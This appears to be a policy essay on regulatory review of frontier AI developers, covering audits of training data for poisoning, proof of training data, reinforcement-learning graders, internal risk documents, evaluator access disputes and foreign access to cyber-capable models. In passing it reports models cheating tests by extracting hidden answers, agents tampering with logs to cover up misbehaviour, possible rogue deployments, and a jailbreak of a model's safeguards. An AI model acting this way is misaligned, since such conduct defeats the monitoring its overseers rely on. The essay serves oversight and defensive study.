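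Under the standard's reference method for assessing the result, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Keyword searches or classifiers also check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that portion must pass.

A manual check of 4,000 samples measures a failure rate near 4% to within about 0.6 percentage points, so it is a reasonable test of overall quality. But a corpus of a billion documents could contain 40 million unacceptable ones without exceeding the limit. In the automated check, a random tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but the keywords and classifiers target categories such as content that violates "core socialist values", and would probably miss a trigger phrase. Even if they caught it, 25 failures would not noticeably change the pass rate. The standard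 separately requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

The checks on where data came from may be more useful for a safety review. The assessor takes at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and checks whether it recorded when and where it got each one. A company that can't produce these records will struggle to trace a poisoned document to its source. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, is unsure how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

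### Sampling where trouble is likely

Reviewers can improve their odds by concentrating on sources that an attacker could reach, such as forums and wikis. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Small sources that the company repeated many times in training also deserve attention, because each document in them has more influence.

An automatic scan can narrow the search further. Suppose it flags a million of the billion documents, including 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. One in 5,000 flagged documents is poisoned, so reading about 15,000 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one. At five minutes each, that takes 1,250 hours, less than one person's working year. It is hard to design a scan that flags the right documents when nobody knows the trigger. The scan could look for unusual phrases that recur across unrelated sources,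 although some harmless phrases do too.

Reviewers can test the company's filters by running their own hazardous documents through a copy of the filtering system, kept apart from the real training data. If the copy catches 950 of 1,000, and the raw corpus contained a million similar documents, about 50,000 probably reached the model. The test documents should include translations, slang and badly scanned pages, because a filter that blocks textbook examples may miss these. Reviewers should also read a sample of documents that barely passed, which could reveal that the company set the threshold too loosely.

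### Proving that the model learned from this data

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof of training data, a way to link a corpus to a model without repeating the whole training run. The company keeps the data in the order used for training, along with the training code and regular checkpoints. It gives the reviewer cryptographic fingerprints of these records, so the reviewer can detect any later changes.

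The reviewer then picks a stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeats it from the earlier one using the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one. The two need only match closely, because repeated training runs vary slightly even when the records are accurate. The reviewer can also test how well a checkpoint predicts documents in the record. Training on a document briefly improves a model's predictions of it, so a checkpoint should predict documents from the latest stretch slightly better than similar documents that come later in the record. If it doesn't, the company probably did not train on the documents from that stretch when it claimed to.

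The memory test cannot reveal data that the company left out of the record, since the reviewer has no copy to test. Repeating stretches of training could reveal it, but only if the reviewer picks a stretch that used it. If a company altered one of 1,000 stretches and the reviewer repeated ten, the chance of catching it would be 1%, at about 1% of the cost of the original run. A few poisoned documents might also change the weights by less than the normal variation between runs. The experiments used models much smaller than frontier ones.

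Zero-knowledge proofs would give stronger assurance, because they let a company prove mathematically that a training process produced certain weights without revealing the data. But in 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with only 10 million weights. For now, an authority could require companies to record fingerprints during training and require staff to sign statements that the record is complete, with penalties for false statements. It could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training.

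### Data that models write themselves

AI models write some of the training data for other models. The company should tell reviewers which model wrote it, what instructions that model received and how the company filtered the results. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second copy became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. A reviewer would have found nothing about owls in the data, so reading the data may not be enough, and reviewers also need to examine the model that wrote it.

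In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a simulated computer with a program to repair. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. There is no fixed corpus to search, so reviewers need the tasks, the graders and a sample of scored attempts. They can test a grader by submitting a solution that cheats, for instance by altering the tests instead of repairing the program. If the grader gives it full marks, the company may have been training its model to cheat.

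A reviewer investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers in METR's tests could look for training environments where the model had access to the answers, then check how often attempts to extract them earned a high score. These training records would also help check a claim that training never rewarded subversion.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

Under the AI Act, companies must publish a summary of what they used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the types of data, their overall size and the main sources. Companies can give the size as a broad range, and the top category for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. For scraped websites, a large company lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it took.

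The completed template can show that a company relied heavily on a particular site, but not which pages remained after filtering. A site that supplied 250 poisoned documents would probably be too small to appear. The template is more useful to an authority that also has the company's confidential inventory and can check the two for contradictions.

California's law is less specific. Since January 2026, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) has required developers to post a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators chose "high-level summary" over a more burdensome "description of each dataset".

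OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It discloses that the data includes public material, partner data, user content and synthetic data, and that some of it may be copyrighted or personal. It names no dataset, and almost any large developer could truthfully publish the same text. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's early disclosure was also broad.

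Elon Musk's xAI is challenging even this requirement as compelled speech, arguing that a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 and that xAI's appeal was still undecided on 28 November. A ruling for xAI would make public summaries harder to require, but it would not necessarily prevent a regulator from inspecting data in confidence.

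### What happened when newspapers searched OpenAI's data

Copyright lawsuits have let outsiders examine training data more closely than any of these disclosure laws has. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to inspect its data in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never let an outside party view the data before.

The New York Times and the Daily News, which were also suing, got a different arrangement that autumn. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its own hardware) on which the newspapers' lawyers and experts could search for their articles. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* reports that the lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November when the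 newspapers told the court about the deletion. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had ended up. Yadav (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Shocking Blunder* that they had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They alleged that it had hidden for two years that it could search its training data and output logs for their content, and that an employee had admitted this under questioning. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). The employee's answer is blacked out in the excerpt published in *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*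 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right.

A regulator can avoid both problems with little effort. Reviewers should save their work to storage that the company cannot alter. On the first day, they should also ask the engineers who manage the corpus to demonstrate every search tool they use, then request the same tools for the review.

In another case, authors negotiated more detailed terms with Anthropic. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), Anthropic would provide an offline computer with a directory of the data and some common analysis software. Visitors could ask for more software five days ahead. They could take notes but not copy data into them, and Anthropic could watch for copying, but only from outside the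 room. If visitors wanted printouts, Anthropic would have five business days to supply them or object.

Most of this would suit a safety review, except that the authority should decide what its reviewers may take away. The lawyers' job was easier in one respect, because they had copies of the articles and books they were looking for, while a safety reviewer may not know what a dangerous document looks like until they find one.

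### Personal data, copyright and retention

Search tools that can find weapons manuals in training data can also expose people's medical histories. Reviewers can limit the intrusion by having searches return counts and masked excerpts first, and by requiring a colleague's approval to search for a named person. People have had little success finding out for themselves what companies hold about them. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* describes personal-data requests that researchers sent to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the request for training data. China's standard requires consent before a company trains on personal information, which is hard to reconcile with collecting text from much of the web.

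Copyright liability gives companies a reason not to keep a good inventory of their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and a list of sources prepared for a safety regulator could help the next group of plaintiffs. An authority could promise not to give its copy to private litigants, but a court might still order the company to hand over the original. The promise would at least keep cooperation with the safety review from adding to the company's legal risk.

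Companies may also delete data before a reviewer asks for it. Court filings revealed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy its pirated files once it has no legal duty to preserve them. That is a sensible remedy for the authors, but it would prevent a later reviewer from checking what the files contained.

Keeping everything creates problems too. In May 2025 the judge in the newspapers' case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats normally kept for 30 days. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its users' privacy, and the parties agreed to narrow the order that October. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) concludes that companies should separate sensitive data from their working systems instead of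 destroying it.

A company could keep a sealed copy of its training data for as long as the model is in use and for a few years afterwards, and open it only for an approved review. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a handful of disks. Images and video take up far more space, so an authority might accept fingerprints, source records and a large random sample instead of a full copy. If another law requires the company to delete a dataset, reviewers should examine it first and record what they find.

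## Reading internal risk documents without making them less candid

Training data can help explain how a model came to behave as it does, but it doesn't record what the company's staff thought about the danger. Reviewers have to learn that from internal documents and the people who wrote them. At Boeing, several employees knew that a test pilot in a simulator had judged a slow response to MCAS to be catastrophic, and an FAA official who had read the company's record of the session would have known too. But people who expect an official to read their notes may write less in them.

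### Which records to request and how to check them

| Record | What it could reveal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of risk reports, with comments | Conclusions that changed between versions, and who asked for the change | Compare the dates of the drafts with the dates of the test results |
| Failed and abandoned tests | Results that the company left out of its safety case | Compare the tests in the safety case with the computing cluster's record of every job it ran |
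| Incident logs | How often the model misbehaved and what staff did about it | Search a random sample of raw usage logs for incidents that the incident log omits |
| Dissent | Objections missing from the final version | Interview the objectors and the managers who overruled them, separately |
| Release decisions | Who approved the model, when, and on what evidence | Compare the date of approval with deployment records |

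New results may justify making a conclusion milder between drafts, so the change alone does not prove dishonesty. Reviewers should look for those results and, if they find none, ask whoever requested the edit to explain it.

Reviewers can estimate how many incidents a company's log has missed by applying a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the log lists 40 incidents, and reviewers searching raw usage records independently find 20, of which 12 are in the log. The log includes 60% of the incidents the reviewers found. If it also includes 60% of all incidents, the total is about 67. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear in both the log and the reviewers' search.

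The raw records may also have gaps. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its monitoring did not cover all of its agents' work and was easy to disable. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its systems where monitoring sampled only 0.2% of activity. Agents may also tamper with the records. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their logging tools as security-critical systems, because AI agents were starting to cover up misbehaviour.

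Interviews help most where nobody wrote anything down. Reviewers should speak to the people who ran the tests as well as the managers who summarised them, and ask each person about the same decision before they can compare answers. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, using redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about how training might make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. No document would have recorded this misunderstanding, because nobody at the company knew about it.

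### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the widest outside look at internal risk information so far. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving, and gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on all four after the companies had decided which non-public facts it could disclose.

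METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. A review of a single product before release would probably not have produced this finding, because it depends on how each company used and supervised its models internally.

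The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

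METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR takes no payment for this work, so the pressure comes entirely from its need for access.

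A public authority should not copy any of those concessions. Comparing companies is one of the most useful things it can do, because a developer that reports far fewer incidents than its rivals may be looking less hard for them. In METR's pilot, four competitors were willing to tell one outside body a good deal in confidence, but METR had few ways to check their answers, so it is unclear how candid they were.

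### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to checking a safety case, because the company sets out an argument and METR looks for faults in it. The most instructive is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

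Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

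Anthropic also let METR see the survey questions. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge staff towards lower estimates.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had no reason to think that the follow-up messages strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. Even so, only employees who gave worrying answers had to explain themselves, which can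 discourage candour even if everyone is polite.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating an important field of research. A regulator could reasonably do the same and accept a model while rejecting the safety case for it. The distinction matters because the developer may rely on the same argument for its next model, when the outside evidence may no longer be reassuring.

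The review took about two months and came out long after the model went on sale. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact. METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for Anthropic's expected corrections, as METR (2026) had done in March with a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. This is a good practice for regulators to adopt, because otherwise a company could correct an error without the public learning that a reviewer had found it.

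METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report in October and November. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could also have requested an outside review of the report. The Trust had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urged it to request one next time.

### How fear of disclosure changes what people write

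Companies argue that if regulators can read everything, staff will stop writing frankly. Staff could leave risks out of their notes, choose words with an inspector in mind, or send every awkward question to a lawyer so that the answer is privileged and courts cannot normally demand it. All three have happened in other settings.

General Motors engineers took years to recognise that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags. An investigation the company commissioned found in 2014 that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A 2008 training presentation had also told staff to avoid dozens of words, including "defect" and "dangerous". Engineers could write that a part "does not perform to design" instead.

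Google, which now develops frontier models, trained employees to "communicate with care". The US Justice Department alleged that staff routinely copied lawyers into sensitive business emails to make the emails look privileged. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in an antitrust case in August 2024 and wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", but he did not penalise the company for doing so.

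These cases are good evidence that the fear is justified, but weaker evidence against giving a safety regulator access. Staff at both companies worried mainly about lawsuits and antitrust enforcement, where one careless sentence can cost a lot of money. No safety regulator was routinely reading their memos, so keeping regulators out would not have made the memos more candid.

### Evidence from drugs, banks, aircraft and hospitals

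The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a long-standing policy of not reading a company's internal quality audits during routine inspections. It can ask the company to certify that it carried out the audits and corrected any problems, and it can still demand the reports when investigating a suspected problem or in a lawsuit. The policy is meant to encourage candid audits. The assumption that companies behave this way is plausible, but no measurements support it. In February 2026 the FDA dropped a similar exemption for makers of medical devices, so inspectors can now read their audits. Comparing device makers' audits from before and after the change could provide some of the missing evidence.

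There is some reason to doubt that outside access makes internal documents less candid. In 1995 the accounting firm Price Waterhouse surveyed American companies about their environmental audits. Those that did not carry out audits mostly saw no need for them, and confidentiality was among their least important reasons. The survey could not establish whether the companies that did audit would have written more frankly in private.

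Bank examiners read much more than drug inspectors do. Since 2006, a federal statute has let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. When Congress created a new consumer regulator for banks, it left that agency out of the rule, and banks objected to handing over privileged material until Congress corrected the omission in 2012. This suggests that legal protection affects what companies will hand over, but it cannot guarantee candour. A Senate investigation found that JPMorgan Chase left data about a growing portfolio of risky trades out of its routine reports to its supervisor in 2012, and the bank went on to lose more than $6 billion on those trades.

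Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and exposure in the press. Parliament then made such reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, and the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase is strong evidence that protection combined with a duty to report can work, but little evidence of what protection would achieve by itself.

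In the United States, pilots and others have sent more than two million reports of hazards and mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA agrees not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The FAA gave the job to NASA because pilots might not report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The total is evidence that people use the system, but nobody knows what share of all incidents they report.

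Evidence from hospitals suggests that confidentiality alone may not lead staff to report incidents. In 2012, government inspectors compared hospitals' internal incident reports with an independent review of patients' records from 2008. Staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Hospital managers said staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as something to report. An AI company may have the same problem if its engineers regard a model's deletion of files as a software bug. A clear definition of an incident might then produce more reports than a promise of confidentiality would.

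The best direct evidence about candour comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Members learned in 1993 that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and it then began to publish them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared what members said before and after. Newer members came better prepared and cited more data, but they took less part in open debate and conformed more. The researchers judged that the benefit outweighed the loss. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) had found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Both effects could easily appear in an AI company's risk meetings, but confidential review by a regulator should have a milder effect than publication.

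### Privilege and self-criticism in court

American courts have never agreed whether to protect a company's criticism of itself. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to let a dead patient's family see the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed the case. The court thought doctors would stop speaking openly if lawyers could use their words in malpractice suits.

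The Supreme Court was more sceptical in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a case about confidential reviews of professors applying for permanent posts. It accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others might support their judgements with specific examples. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have good cause to look for hazards whatever the courts decide. Courts have also disagreed about reports that airline pilots file under the same type of safety programme. One court protected the reports after a crash in Colombia, while another ordered their release after a crash in Kentucky.

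A frontier developer therefore cannot count on keeping a risk memo out of a lawsuit. It might try to make the memo privileged by sending it to a lawyer, but under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, not the underlying facts. A reviewer who cannot read a lawyer's analysis of a failed safety test can still ask for the test record and interview the engineer who ran it.

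Companies face a larger risk when they share documents voluntarily. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government loses the privilege against everyone else. An AI company in San Francisco that volunteers a lawyer's memo to a federal testing centre could later have to give the memo to people suing the company. Congress could remove this obstacle by extending to AI developers the rule that lets banks share privileged documents with their regulators without losing the privilege against others.

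### Duties to record and protection for whistleblowers

An authority can also make it riskier for companies to stay silent about problems than to record them candidly. If the law requires a written risk assessment before each release, a company that releases a model without one breaks the law. A penalty for leaving out known problems gives managers a reason to want frank notes, which prove that they hid nothing. California's SB 53 already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission can fine a company that supplies misleading information.

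Those penalties work only if someone can discover the omission, and employees are well placed to do so. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Among the cases where it was possible to identify who revealed the fraud, employees exposed 17% and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%. Employees exposed a larger share in healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers. But most of the employees whose names became known lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

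SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who assess risk report dangers anonymously within the company, and to keep them updated on its response. The EU's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither measure fully covers an employee who takes a concern to a private evaluator, a gap that became important at OpenAI that autumn.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

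On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, and wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

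ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it did not fire them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It did not specify what they had shared. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

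Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's questions, because three colleagues lost their jobs and it is unclear what employees are allowed to share.

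Current law would not clearly protect employees who answer a private evaluator's questions. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers confidential reports to government officials and lawyers, and METR, a private evaluator, is neither. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to certain people within the company. A legislature that relies on private evaluators should extend the same protection to employees who speak to them. An evaluator and a company can also agree in writing, before work starts, on what staff may discuss. OpenAI included employee discussions and the handling of disputes in the protocols it announced in November for its embedded assessments.

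### Who decides what reviewers publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

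*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by newer ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Even this would be an improvement on a year earlier, when OpenAI had the final say over which parts of evaluators' findings appeared in its system cards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

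The companies have some good reasons to redact. A description of how to evade a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to evade it, which may include the model. Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from its public August report to keep them out of search results and training data. But a source told Reuters that evaluators can need information that companies consider crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk. The amount of computing power used in training is one example, because a large increase makes it less safe to assume that a new model will behave like the last one.

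The agreements OpenAI signed in November only partly settle the dispute. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for the nonprofit research lab, whose staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They can read safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The lab can tell the public what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

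That committee gives someone outside management an unredacted copy, which METR's earlier arrangements did not always do. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and the ban on publishing results about internal models keeps outsiders from learning about the period they already know least about. A regulator should receive the unredacted copy as well.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its four-month project at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the project and might have left it unable to reach a definitive finding. Without that right, a later report that found no problem might have looked much more reassuring than it should.

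Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable if the delay has a limit. Google's security researchers normally give other companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing its details. An authority could set a similar period for AI findings, with a shorter one when users are already in danger.

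Laws may eventually settle part of the argument. Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The contents of these summaries will matter as much as the duty to publish them, and each should at least state what the auditors requested but did not receive.

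### Comparing the designs

| Design | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing with the authority | Staff need not fear headlines or competitors | The public cannot judge the authority's work |
| Limits on use in lawsuits | Removes the threat that most affected behaviour at General Motors and Google | Injured people may lose evidence, and companies may label ordinary records as protected |
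| Mandatory decision records | Makes missing documents a violation | Staff may fill in the form without saying anything |
| Interviews | Reach what nobody wrote down | Memories fade, and employees may fear for their jobs |

Confidential filing is the easiest protection to introduce, but on its own it probably does the least for candour, because a document held by a regulator can still be disclosed in court. Limits on what can be used in lawsuits address that risk more directly. Congress has barred parties in damages suits from using the final reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, although they can still use the facts its investigators collected. American patient safety law similarly protects a hospital's analysis of an error but not the patient's medical record.

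An AI law could likewise keep test results, incident logs and transcripts available to anyone with a legal right to them, but bar the use of a risk assessment written for the regulator as evidence in a damages suit. The regulator should still be able to use the assessment to block a release or punish a false statement. Otherwise, a company could admit to a serious danger in writing and carry on.

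A company should get this protection only if it has kept a proper decision record, much as Danish controllers received confidentiality along with a duty to report. For each release, the record could name the model version, the people who approved it, the safety claims they relied on, and every relevant test that failed or that staff abandoned. It should also include objections. NASA has a useful procedure for serious technical disagreements. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations, so an objector does not have to rely on a manager's description of the objection.

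The company could give the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of the record on the day of the decision. Officials would not need to read the record then, but they could tell if it was later changed. To discourage records with little substance, they could choose a few decisions each year, interview the people involved and compare their accounts with the file. The authority should choose whom to interview and let employees speak without a manager or company lawyer in the room. It should also contact those employees again some months later, since retaliation may not come until the officials have left.

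## When a foreign regulator asks for access

Companies develop most frontier models in the United States or China and sell them in many other countries. Regulators in those countries may want to check a model's safety case, but the developer's home government may treat the model as a strategic asset and object to foreign officials examining it. This conflict arose in 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

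### Europe's talks over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies, but did not offer it in the European Union. The European Commission began talks with the company. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier argued that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, which covers risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", RTÉ reported.

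By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without a promise of access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes OpenAI's negotiator, George Osborne, as wanting to make sure Europe's institutions and infrastructure were "properly defended". OpenAI also stood to gain from looking more helpful than its rival. Anthropic had declined a meeting at the European Parliament the week before, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It had limited access to Mythos because it considered the model too dangerous for public release. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had formally requested access to Mythos, or how officials would keep a model secure.

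Anthropic also faced pressure from the White House, which had asked it not to give Mythos to more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the wrong people would gain access to Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific legal power to enforce the request.

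ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Commission had gained its enforcement powers five weeks before ENISA received Mythos 5, and Regnier had said in May that it would use them to get Mythos if necessary. In September he credited "constructive engagement" for the access, so it is unclear how much the threat helped. The EU still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

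ENISA helps European countries defend their networks and does not enforce the AI Act, so its access was not a review of Anthropic's safety case. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

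The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given no specific details of the danger and that the bypass was narrow. The company later found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

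Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, but made no similar promise to other governments. While the order lasted, it denied access to European officials testing Fable 5 for safety as well as to foreign hackers.

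### Britain loses early access and regains it

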